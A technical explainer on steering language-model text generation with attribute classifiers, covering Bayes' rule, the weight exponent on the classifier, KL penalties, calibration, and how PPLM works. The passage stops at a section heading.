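# Steering text generation with attribute classifiers: PPLM, GeDi and the weight on the classifier

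## Conditioning a language model on an attribute

A language model can produce text one piece at a time by drawing from the probabilities it assigns. Without further guidance, it produces whatever its training data made likely. Users often want something narrower, such as a review that praises the film or a reply free of insults. Researchers call this controllable text generation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define it as generating from the probability of a text given some condition, without loss of fluency or variety. Developers can build the condition in during training or impose it later, while the finished model is generating. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, list three ways to impose it during generation: wording the prompt carefully, altering the model's internal activations, and altering the probabilities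 of the next word.

Several methods steer text during generation with a classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that estimates whether a text has the wanted property. The two best known are PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020). Each combines the language model's probabilities with the classifier's, exactly or approximately, and has a setting for how strongly the classifier influences the text. Their experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than those of 2026, but the arithmetic is the same for any model that generates text token by token.

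### Tokens, logits and the choice of the next word

A language model handles text in units called tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed in advance. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) used a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times as large as those of similar models at the time.

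Write x for a whole text and x_{1:t} for its first t tokens, the prefix. The base model, p, is the unmodified model whose output someone wants to steer. Given a prefix, it computes a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(x_{t+1} = i | x_{1:t}) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax exponentiates the logits and normalises them to give the next-token distribution. Multiplying a token's probability by a factor and renormalising is therefore the same as adding the logarithm of that factor to the token's logit. Papers on steering use both descriptions, and a method that "adds a score to the logits" is often multiplying probabilities.

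The chain rule of probability links single tokens to whole texts:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · p(x_3 | x_{1:2}) · … · p(x_n | x_{1:n−1})

A model that supplies next-token distributions therefore also supplies a probability for any complete text.

Suppose the prefix is "The film was" and only four tokens can follow: *fine* with probability 0.5, *dull* with 0.3, *superb* with 0.1 and *long* with 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it picks *fine* every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks *superb* one time in ten. Beam search generalizes greedy decoding. It keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and returns the most probable text it finds.

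*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that when GPT-2 did open-ended writing, beam search, which looks for the most probable text, fell into loops, such as repeating the name of one Mexican university, while plain sampling drifted into nonsense. The paper traced the nonsense to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Their combined probability is high enough that a sampler soon picks one, and the odd word then becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

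The usual remedy is to cut off the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, so the set shrinks when the distribution is peaked and grows when many tokens are plausible. A third control, temperature, divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, which sharpens the distribution if the constant is below 1 and flattens it if the constant is above 1.

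In the film example, top-k with k = 2 leaves *fine* at 0.625 and *dull* at 0.375, and a nucleus threshold of 0.8 leaves the same pair. Both remove *superb*. If truncation comes before steering towards a favourable review, no later multiplication can bring *superb* back, because its probability is already zero.

### Bayes' rule for text

An attribute classifier takes a text x and estimates the probability p(a|x) that x has attribute a. A classifier for several classes outputs one probability per class, and these sum to 1. Developers usually train attribute classifiers on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They cannot generate text on their own.

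The quantity wanted for steering runs the other way: p(x|a), the probability of a text given that it has the attribute. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the overall share of the base model's output that has the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result, and one can write

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

where ∝ means "proportional to". A text needs a reasonable score on both factors. A string of disconnected praise gets almost nothing from p(x), and a well-written demolition of the film gets almost nothing from p(a|x).

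The main appeal is that a new attribute requires training only a new classifier. Different people can train the two factors at different times on different data, and multiplying the factors gives a conditional generator without further training. In the main experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, the base model had 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the classifier added about a thousand per attribute.

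The rule is exact, but its inputs are estimates, so it gives the true conditional distribution only if the classifier's probabilities are right for the kind of text the base model produces. A classifier trained on film reviews may well be wrong about recipes.

Renormalising the product p(x) · p(a|x) would require summing it over all possible texts, which is infeasible. One exact sampling method avoids the sum. It has the base model finish a text, keeps that text with probability p(a|x), and otherwise discards it and tries again. The kept texts follow p(x|a) exactly, but each takes 1/p(a) attempts on average, or a thousand if one text in a thousand has the attribute.

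Hence the interest in steering during generation. Bayes' rule holds for the next token as well:

p(x_{t+1} | x_{1:t}, a) ∝ p(x_{t+1} | x_{1:t}) · p(a | x_{1:t+1})

The second factor is now the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given only the text so far. A model that estimates this is called a prefix classifier. Its task is harder than classifying complete texts, because a review that opens with *fine* can still turn out negative.

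Suppose a is "the review is positive", and the prefix classifier gives 0.6 for a text beginning "The film was fine", 0.1 if *dull* replaces *fine*, 0.95 for *superb* and 0.4 for *long*.

| Next token | Base model | Classifier | Product | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.645 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| superb | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.204 |
| long | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.086 |

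The products sum to 0.465, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The total is the probability that a review starting "The film was" turns out positive without steering. A token's probability rises if the classifier's probability for it is above 0.465 and falls if the classifier's probability is below that. The probability of *superb* therefore doubles, that of *dull* falls by more than three quarters, and that of *long*, which is only mildly negative, falls slightly.

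*Fine* is still the most probable word. Greedy decoding would pick it with or without the classifier, and even sampling would produce the enthusiastic word only about one time in five. These probabilities are correct under Bayes' rule, since most positive reviews in this toy world begin with *fine*. Users who want more enthusiasm have to give the classifier more weight than the rule does. Most methods let them do this by raising the classifier's probability to a power ω, called the weight, and ω = 1 gives the table above.

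Experiments commonly use three automatic measures to check whether the attribute appeared and how steering affected the writing. Label fidelity is the share of generated texts that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text, so surprising text scores high and a low score roughly indicates fluency. Dist-n, which goes back to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), is the number of distinct n-word sequences divided by the total number of words. It falls when the text is repetitive. All three measures can mislead. For example, the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues got from beam search had very low perplexity.

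### Earlier uses of the same product

Machine translation used this decomposition decades before PPLM. Warren Weaver suggested treating translation as a noisy channel in the early days of information theory, as *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) recounts, and researchers took the idea up again in the 1990s. In this approach, a French sentence f is treated as a garbled version of an English sentence e, which the translator has to recover. Brown and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, used Bayes' theorem to show that the best choice is the e that maximises Pr(e) · Pr(f|e). The first factor is a language model of English, and the second measures how well e accounts for the French. Replacing the French sentence with an attribute gives the formula for steering, except that translation looks for the single best e,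 while text generation usually aims for varied samples.

Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, rebuilt the scheme with neural networks. They argued mainly that paired examples are scarce, while a language model can learn from plentiful unpaired text. On a task of compressing a news sentence into a headline, a direct model trained on a million pairs scored 31.25 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human headlines. The two-part model scored 31.96 on the same pairs, and 32.65 once its language model had been trained on 3.8 million headlines. The gains were modest and shrank when the direct model had more pairs to learn from. Two practical details from this work come up again in text steering. Scoring every possible next word with the second model was too slow, so Yu and colleagues used a faster model to produce a shortlist. They also gave each log-probability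 its own multiplier, tuned on held-out data, instead of simply multiplying the factors as in Bayes' rule.

Weighted decoding, which changes each candidate token's probability by a score for the attribute before choosing one, arrived by a less principled road. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a system that composes poems and gave its users sliders for style. For each candidate word w the system computed

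score(w) = log p(w) + Σ_i w_i · f_i(w)

plus the score of the lines so far. Each f_i is a simple feature of the word (membership in a list of curse words, a sentiment value from a dictionary, alliteration with the word before) and each w_i is a slider position. In 71 percent of the sessions the user rated at least one adjusted poem above the default. Taking exponentials shows that the sliders multiply the word's probability, as a classifier would. But a dictionary value for one word is no estimate of whether the finished poem will be cheerful, so the product is not the conditional distribution of anything in particular.

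Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, replaced the word lists with trained discriminators. One detected repetition, another contradiction, and others covered relevance and word choice. The objective was still a language model's log-probability plus a weighted sum of scores. When the scores are log-probabilities, this becomes Bayes' rule with an exponent on each classifier. The researchers trained most of the discriminators on prefixes, since beam search would apply them to unfinished text, and learned the weights by comparing the system's output with human continuations. On passages from novels, judges preferred the result to plain beam search from the same language model by 47 percent to 32. Generation was slower because every candidate had to go through the discriminators. Krause and colleagues later gave this slowdown, which grows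 in proportion to the number of candidates, as a reason for building GeDi.

PPLM takes its name and much of its method from work on images. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) combined an image generator with a replaceable classifier and sampled from the product of the two in small repeated steps. Each step moves the picture toward looking like a typical image and toward a higher classifier score for a class such as "cardoon", and adds a little noise for variety. Without the pull toward typical images, the procedure finds "fooling" examples, unrecognisable patterns to which the classifier gives high confidence. Text steering can fail in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues also found that separate multipliers for the two pulls worked better than the single multiplier in their derivation.

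### Training the conditional model outright

The alternative is to learn p(x|a) directly, as Keskar and colleagues did with CTRL at the software company Salesforce. They put a control code at the start of every training sequence, naming its source or type, and trained the model to predict the text that followed. This makes CTRL a class-conditional language model. At generation time, the user supplies a code and the model continues from it. Given the opening "A knife", CTRL produced a scene with a scream and a spider when the code was for horror, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 when the code was for reviews.

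CTRL generates text without a classifier, using one ordinary pass through the model for each token, but it took a lot of computation to train. The model has 1.63 billion parameters, and training it on 140 gigabytes of text took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of Google's specialised hardware. Its codes were also fixed before training began, so controlling any other attribute required more training.

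Krause and colleagues raise two further problems with control codes. A code tends to bring in everything else about its source along with the wanted quality, so text generated under a code for product reviews reads like a product review whatever the prompt was. Codes also specify what to write, which helps little when the aim is to avoid something, such as toxic language. Krause and colleagues kept the class-conditional model but used Bayes' rule to turn it into a classifier. Keskar and colleagues had already done this with CTRL to estimate which source a text most resembled.

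## Raising the classifier's probability to a power

Putting an exponent on the classifier's factor in Bayes' rule gives the weighted distribution over whole texts:

p_ω(x) = p(x) · p(a|x)^ω / Z_ω, with Z_ω = Σ_x p(x) · p(a|x)^ω

The constant Z_ω, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, drops out when one compares two texts x and y:

p_ω(x) / p_ω(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] · [p(a|x) / p(a|y)]^ω

Each increase of 1 in ω multiplies the relative probability of two texts by the ratio of their classifier probabilities once more. At ω = 0, p_ω is the base model, and at ω = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Weights between 0 and 1 steer less than Bayes' rule, and weights above 1 steer more. As ω tends to infinity, all the probability moves to the texts with the highest p(a|x) among those with nonzero probability under the base model. Texts that tie for the highest value keep their base-model proportions.

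Some attributes are matters of fact, such as whether a text contains the word "film". A correct classifier for such an attribute gives every text a probability of 0 or 1. Since 0 and 1 do not change when raised to a positive power, every weight above 0 produces the same distribution. The size of a positive weight matters only when the classifier gives some texts a probability between 0 and 1.

The table below continues the film example, assuming that the review is a single sentence, so each of the four words completes a text. Here the classifier's probability is the share of readers who would call that text positive. The last column is the chance that a reader who had no part in the steering would call a text drawn from the weighted distribution positive.

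| ω | fine | dull | superb | long | Fresh judge says positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.065 | 0.204 | 0.086 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.001 | 0.428 | 0.032 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 93% |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 95% |

As ω increases, the probability of *fine* rises at first, because the classifier scores it higher than *dull* and *long*, and then falls, because the classifier scores *superb* higher still. *Fine* and *superb* are equally probable at about ω = 3.5, where greedy decoding would switch from *fine* to *superb*.

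The row for ω = 1 shows why exact conditioning often looks too weak. A user who asks for positive reviews gets the mathematically correct distribution, but more than a third of the reviews fail to convince a new reader. Bayes' rule conditions on only one reader's approval, so lukewarm texts that six readers in ten approve of often get through because they are common. In general, conditioning raises a new reader's approval rate by the variance of p(a|x) across the base model's texts divided by the mean, which here is 0.073 / 0.465, or about 16 percentage points. If the base model wrote almost nothing but lukewarm reviews, the variance would be small and the approval rate would hardly rise.

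Image researchers had a similar problem with diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many small steps. A classifier can nudge each step towards a wanted class. Dhariwal and Nichol, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), multiplied this nudge by a scale that has the same role as ω. At scale 1, their classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50 percent probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like it. Larger scales raised that probability to nearly 100 percent, and the pictures made at scale 10 were recognisable as corgis, the intended class. Between scales 1 and 10, precision, a measure of how realistic the samples are, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

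Part of the explanation is probably the same as in the film example. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that a low scale leaves samples in regions where the classes overlap, and a high scale with a well-trained classifier can avoid those regions. But people can usually tell whether a photograph shows a corgi, so exact conditioning should have done better than 50 percent. Errors in the classifier or in the stepwise sampling must cause some of the shortfall.

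### A panel of judges who all say yes

When the weight ω is a whole number, p(a|x)^ω is the probability that ω independent judges all approve a text, if each approves it with probability p(a|x). By Bayes' rule, p_ω is therefore the distribution of generated texts given that all ω judges approve. The keep-or-discard method from the previous section samples from it exactly if we keep a text only when every judge approves. In the film example, this takes about two attempts per kept text with one judge, five with three judges and sixteen with ten.

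*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) applies this argument to a different problem. Bayesian neural networks keep a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single best setting. Researchers had found that these networks classify images better when the training labels count for more than Bayes' rule allows. Aitchison pointed out that the curators of standard image collections had kept only unambiguous pictures. If a picture enters the collection only when S labellers agree, its label provides as much evidence as S labels, so the label's likelihood should be raised to the power S.

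The experiments partly support this. In Aitchison's synthetic data, the best exponent rose with the number of labellers and roughly matched it. Aitchison also used CIFAR-10H, a set of pictures each labelled by about 50 people. Training on all the labels instead of one per picture almost eliminated the benefit of extra sharpening. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested the idea with different weights and found that a weight much smaller than the number of labellers was enough. So having several labellers explains why an exponent above 1 can be legitimate, but their number is a poor guide to which exponent to use.

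For text, the interpretation depends on where the classifier's uncertainty comes from. Suppose "The film was fine" gets 0.6 because six readers in ten take it as praise. Each additional judge then adds information, so raising the probability to a power is correct. Now suppose a classifier gives 0.6 to "The film was sick" because it cannot distinguish slang praise from a complaint, although every reader who knows the context can. The judges will all vote the same way, so the probability that they all say yes is 0.6 however many there are, and the correct exponent stays at 1. Real classifiers mix both kinds of uncertainty. The published weights for GeDi run from 30 to 150, and it is hard to believe that its classifier is equivalent to that many independent readers.

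### The price of leaving the base model

The weighted distribution also solves an optimisation problem, and this works for any positive ω, whole or not. Suppose one may choose any distribution q over texts. One wants q to produce texts that the classifier rates highly, and one also wants it to stay close to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) · log[q(x) / p(x)]

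It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The quantity to maximise is

J(q) = ω · E_q[log p(a|x)] − KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(q) = Σ_x q(x) · [log(p(x) · p(a|x)^ω) − log q(x)]

By definition p(x) · p(a|x)^ω equals Z_ω · p_ω(x), so

J(q) = log Z_ω − KL(q‖p_ω)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is a penalty that vanishes only when q = p_ω, so the weighted distribution is the unique maximizer of J. Dividing J by ω leaves the maximizer unchanged and gives E_q[log p(a|x)] − (1/ω) · KL(q‖p). In this form, a gain of 1/ω nats in the expected log-probability of the attribute offsets each nat of divergence from the base model. The required gain is one nat under Bayes' rule, where ω = 1, and a tenth of a nat when ω = 10.

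In the film example, ω = 1 moves the distribution 0.20 nats from the base model, ω = 3 moves it 0.62 and ω = 10 moves it 2.03. The first 0.20 nats raise the fresh judge's approval by 16 points, while the 1.41 nats added between ω = 3 and ω = 10 raise it by only 19.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the same mathematics to fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a reward r(x), usually minus a penalty of β times the model's KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result is the distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is log p(a|x) and β is 1/ω, this is the weighted distribution. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β = 1 the fine-tuned model's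 target is exactly the original model conditioned on being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof with β left explicit. On this view, PPLM and fine-tuning can have the same target distribution but approximate it differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that weakening the KL penalty turns a modest update on the evidence into one that treats the evidence as close to certain.

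Removing the penalty corresponds to letting ω go to infinity. The best strategy is then to produce the highest-scoring text every time, or any of the top-scoring texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective gives no reward for variety. Imperfect rewards and poor training are separate problems that make the collapse worse.

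The derivation does not justify a large weight over a small one, because every positive ω is optimal for some penalty on departing from the language model. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little help with choosing such settings. The derivation also assumes that the average of log p(a|x) is the right quantity to maximise. A developer who cares about the share of readers who approve would instead maximise the average of p(a|x), which gives a different distribution, proportional to p(x) · exp(ω · p(a|x)). With the logarithm, a fall in p(a|x) from 0.1 to 0.01 is as bad as a fall from 1 to 0.1. That may suit toxicity, where the worst texts matter most, better than it suits film reviews.

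### Correcting an underconfident classifier

A more practical defence of ω > 1 is that it can correct poor calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts it rates at 0.7, 70 percent have the attribute. An underconfident classifier's probabilities are less extreme than they should be, and sharpening them could bring the product closer to the true conditional distribution.

This works exactly when the true probability is proportional to the classifier's probability raised to the power ω, for every text the base model might write. Then p_ω is the correct p(x|a), and using ω = 1 would steer more weakly than Bayes' rule requires. Developers can check this by comparing the classifier's probabilities with human labels on the base model's output. If the labels support an exponent of 1.5, only that much of a weight of 30 corrects the classifier's probabilities.

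The condition is fairly special. An underconfident two-class classifier more often has logits that are too close to zero. Scaling the logits corrects this, but that is a different operation from raising the probability to a power. An overconfident classifier would need an exponent below 1. In the film example, the classifier is correct by construction, yet exact conditioning still satisfies only 62 percent of fresh judges.

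Evidence from image generation also counts against underconfidence as the general explanation. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found classifiers that were overconfident, often while the image was still half-formed. For the quarter of samples with the highest confidence, the classifier stayed nearly certain for most of the process. When a classifier is nearly certain, small changes to the image barely alter its output, so the push towards the class vanishes. Krause and colleagues had a similar problem with text while building GeDi. Late in a long text, their classifier gave 0 or 1 to every candidate next word, so its scores no longer helped choose between them. They divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which makes the classifier less confident, and also used ω > 1.

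A large weight can partly make up for such saturation. If two texts score 0.999 and 0.9999, the second text's score raised to the power ω is less than 0.1 percent higher than the first's at ω = 1 and about 9 percent higher at ω = 100. So, contrary to the usual explanation, a developer may need a high weight because the classifier is overconfident. The high weight also magnifies any noise in the third decimal place.

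Better calibration seems to help directly. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared three classifiers by their average gap between confidence and accuracy. As the gap fell from 0.51 to 0.35 to 0.28, FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, fell from 8.27 to 7.17 to 6.94. Smoothing one classifier's internal functions cut its gap from 0.34 to 0.07 and its FID from 7.17 to 6.61. Javid and colleagues got an improvement of about 3 percent from fine-tuning a classifier for calibration. These results are for images, and the comparison covers only three classifiers, but they suggest improving a classifier's calibration before increasing its weight.

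### Three settings called temperature

Sampling temperature, 1/ω and the scale of the classifier's logits can all go by the name of temperature, and they do different things.

Applied to whole texts, a sampling temperature T raises the entire product p(x) · p(a|x) to the power 1/T, so a low temperature exaggerates the base model's preferences as well as the classifier's. The quantity 1/ω, which is the β of KL-penalised training, affects only the classifier's factor. Aitchison draws a corresponding distinction in Bayesian networks between "cold" posteriors, which sharpen both the prior and the likelihood, and "tempered" ones, which sharpen only the likelihood.

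A two-class classifier computes a single logit z and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Multiplying the logit by ω before applying the sigmoid gives σ(ωz), not σ(z)^ω. If σ(z) = 0.75 and ω = 2, then σ(z)^ω is 0.5625 and σ(ωz) is 0.9.

Both numbers can be read as probabilities for a panel of judges. Two independent judges who each say yes with probability 0.75 both say yes with probability 0.5625 and both say no with probability 0.0625, so they agree with probability 0.625. Given that they agree, the probability that they said yes is 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9. For ω judges, σ(z)^ω is the probability that all of them say yes, and σ(ωz) is the probability that they said yes given that they all agree. Aitchison derives the second expression for any number of classes and warns against substituting it for the first, because the judges' agreement is also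 evidence.

The table applies a factor of 3 to the film example in each of the three ways, starting from the Bayes' rule distribution.

| Setting | fine | dull | superb | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.645 | 0.065 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| Sampling temperature 1/3 | 0.966 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Weight ω = 3 | 0.539 | 0.001 | 0.428 | 0.032 |
| Classifier logits × 3 | 0.758 | 0.001 | 0.196 | 0.045 |

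Lowering the sampling temperature to get more enthusiastic text produces *fine* 97 percent of the time. Scaling the classifier's logits removes the negative words but does not favor *superb* over *fine*, because *fine* already counts as positive and scaling moves its probability closer to one. In the limit, scaling the logits keeps every text that the classifier rates above one half, in the base model's proportions, and discards those below it, while raising the probability to a power keeps only the top-scoring texts. Scaling the logits and raising the probability to a power are nearly equivalent when the attribute is improbable for every candidate, because σ(z) is then close to exp(z).

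Some systems contain more than one of these controls. The 2020 version of GeDi, described by Krause and colleagues, has a learned scale inside the classifier and ω outside it. The image sampler of Javid and colleagues has two classifier temperatures and a separate guidance scale. Its temperatures multiply the logits instead of dividing them, so a higher value sharpens the classifier's distribution, and a reported "temperature of 2" is hard to interpret without the formula.

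### Whether a weight other than 1 is principled

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers generation with a prefix classifier and leaves its weight at 1. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's output logits by a constant would be a trivial way to adjust the strength, but they decline to do so because it "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Taken literally, this rules out σ(ωz), but the objection also applies to σ(z)^ω. They wanted to add an attribute while otherwise leaving the base model's distribution intact. For example, a Spanish sentence translated into formal English should keep its original meaning.

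Krause and colleagues use Bayes' rule to build the classifier, but they raise its probability to the power ω as part of what they call a "weighted decoding heuristic". They set ω > 1 to push harder towards the wanted class. In the 2020 version, they say their heuristics worked well in practice but are "not necessarily optimal". *Generative Models* (2026), describing the same step for images, still calls it a common heuristic and gives values above 1 as typical.

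The two groups also had different attributes in mind. One of Yang and Klein's tasks was completing a couplet in the right metre and rhyme, as judged by a rule-based checker. A finished couplet either passes or fails, so the weighted distribution over whole texts is the same for every positive ω, and departing from Bayes' rule has little benefit. GeDi's main targets were sentiment and toxicity. Krause and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about toxicity, and for an attribute like that, exact conditioning still produces a good deal of borderline text.

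A weight above 1 makes samples less representative. In the film example, most positive reviews say *fine*, but nearly all of those sampled at ω = 10 would say *superb*. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026), which puts the same exponent on its classifier term, cites a proof that diversity falls as the exponent grows. *CaliBench* (2026) measured the loss by having a video model generate dice rolls. The model used classifier-free guidance, which replaces a separate classifier with the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. At the default scale of 6, about 28 percent of the rolls would have had to land on other faces to make the results even, and higher scales concentrated the rolls further on the favoured faces. Lowering the scale could remove the bias entirely, but then fewer videos showed a scorable result. The figures are rough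 because there were only 32 videos at each setting.

Yang and Klein are right that ω ≠ 1 no longer gives the base model conditioned on the attribute, so anyone who needs the true frequencies, for instance to simulate what customers would write, needs ω = 1. Other weights are also principled, since each gives the exact solution for a stricter condition, such as unanimous approval, or for a stated penalty on departing from the base model. The theory doesn't determine how strict the condition should be, so developers have to decide by looking at what the steered model writes.

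## How PPLM steers with the classifier's gradient

Multiplying each candidate token's probability by a classifier's probability requires a classifier score for every candidate. Dathathri and colleagues avoided this in PPLM by using the classifier's gradient to change the numbers in which the base model stores the text so far. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the classifier's score for the attribute fastest. PPLM moves the numbers slightly in that direction, and the base model then continues from the altered state with its parameters unchanged.

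### One step, in order

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built from a stack of layers. In every layer, each token has a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Programs cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them for each new token. H denotes the cached keys and values of all tokens before the latest one. The earlier text affects the next-token distribution only through H, so changing H is enough to steer what follows. Dathathri and colleagues describe such changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

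PPLM generates one token as follows:

1. The base model takes the latest token and H and computes a next-token distribution (the forward pass).
2. The attribute model computes a score, log p(a|x), from the result.
3. A backward pass through the network computes g, the gradient of that score with respect to ΔH, a change to the cache that starts at zero.
4. PPLM updates the change: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^n. It then repeats steps 1 to 4 with the altered cache, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
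5. A last forward pass with H + ΔH gives the steered distribution, p̃.
6. PPLM mixes p̃ with the base model's own distribution p and samples a token from the ten most probable.

In the fourth step, α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, computed separately for each layer. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set n to 1, so each layer's update has length α regardless of the gradient's size. The update is therefore as large when the classifier is nearly certain as when it is undecided. This avoids the saturation that affected the image samplers, though the direction of a tiny gradient may be mostly noise.

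For topics, PPLM set n to 1.5 and divided the gradient by the largest gradient length so far in the text instead of the current length. This made the updates smaller where a topic word was unlikely to come next. The aim was for a topic word to appear at least once in the passage, and dividing by the current length would have pushed for one at every position. PPLM also edited only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens when steering topics, which made the text more fluent, but edited the whole cache for sentiment.

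This takes a lot of computation. For each token, ten updates require ten forward and ten backward passes through the base model, followed by a final forward pass. Later methods such as GeDi avoid these backward passes.

### A list of words or a small classifier

The simpler of the two attribute models is a bag of words, a list that someone has drawn up for a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is on the list:

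log p(a|x) = log Σ_{w in list} p̃(w | x_{1:t})

The science list includes *atom*, *experiment*, *laws* and *telescope*, and the space list has only 18 words. Scoring with a list requires no training, but the score measures only how likely a listed word is to come next. Like the word scores in Hafez, it doesn't estimate whether the finished text will have the attribute.

Even so, steering towards the list brings in related words that are not on it. In one science sample, *question* and *philosophers* appeared before the first listed word, *laws*. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to the altered cache, which shifts the model's representation of what the text is about. Multiplying the probabilities of listed words directly would leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged.

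The other attribute model is a trained classifier with a single layer. It averages the base model's hidden states (the vectors the model's last layer produces for each token) over the text and uses the result to compute a probability for each class. Dathathri and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier, which has five classes, on sentences from film reviews, then used it to steer continuations of openings such as "The potato" and "The country".

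With this classifier, unlike with the word list, the score depends on which token comes next, and a gradient cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. PPLM therefore feeds the network a soft token instead of a single chosen one. The soft token is the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities under p̃. In the film example, the soft token at the start would be 50 percent *fine*, 30 percent *dull*, 10 percent *superb* and 10 percent *long*. The network computes a hidden state for this blend, the classifier includes it in its average, and the gradient can then flow back to the cache.

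The estimate is biased, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. The network's output for an average of four words generally differs from the average of its outputs for the four words, and the network was not trained on such averages. They considered two standard alternatives, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, but expected both to slow convergence. The method also evaluates the text only one token ahead, so it favours words that make the text sound positive now over words that lead to a positive ending.

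### Two brakes

Raising the classifier's score soon ruins the text unless PPLM also keeps it close to ordinary language. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (Madotto, Molino and Liu, 2019) gives "great great great great great" as an example. PPLM limits this problem in two ways.

PPLM subtracts a KL penalty, λ · KL(p̃‖p) with λ = 0.01, from the attribute score before taking the gradient. λ plays roughly the role of 1/ω in the objective that the weighted distribution maximises, so λ = 0.01 would correspond to a weight of ω = 100.

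The word list shows how weak the KL penalty is. Let b be the total probability of the listed words. Multiplying the probabilities of all listed words by the same factor increases b with the least KL divergence. At the maximum of log b − λ · KL, the log-odds of b are higher by 1/(λb), which is at least 100 when λ is 0.01. If PPLM could reach this maximum, practically every token would be a listed word. PPLM stops long before that because it takes only a few short steps, so the step size and the number of updates limit the change more than the KL penalty does.

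The other brake acts after the updates. PPLM draws the next token from a geometric mixture of the steered and unsteered distributions:

p_mix(i) = p̃(i)^γ · p(i)^(1−γ) / β

Here β makes the probabilities sum to 1, and Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Rearranging the formula gives

p_mix(i) = p(i) · [p̃(i) / p(i)]^γ / β

Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of a token's conditional probability to its unconditional probability is proportional to p(a | x_{1:t}, i), the prefix classifier's probability of the attribute given the text with that token added. The ratio p̃/p therefore acts as an implied classifier, with γ as its exponent. If p̃ were exactly the Bayes' rule distribution in the film example, a γ of 0.9 would be equivalent to a weight ω of 0.9, lowering the probability of *superb* from 0.204 to 0.194 and raising that of *dull* from 0.065 to 0.077.

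The mixture matters more for tokens to which the base model gives very low probability. Suppose the updates have raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten. Before renormalisation, a γ of 0.9 cuts that to about 0.03, and a γ of 0.8 cuts it to 0.01.

### What the step size does

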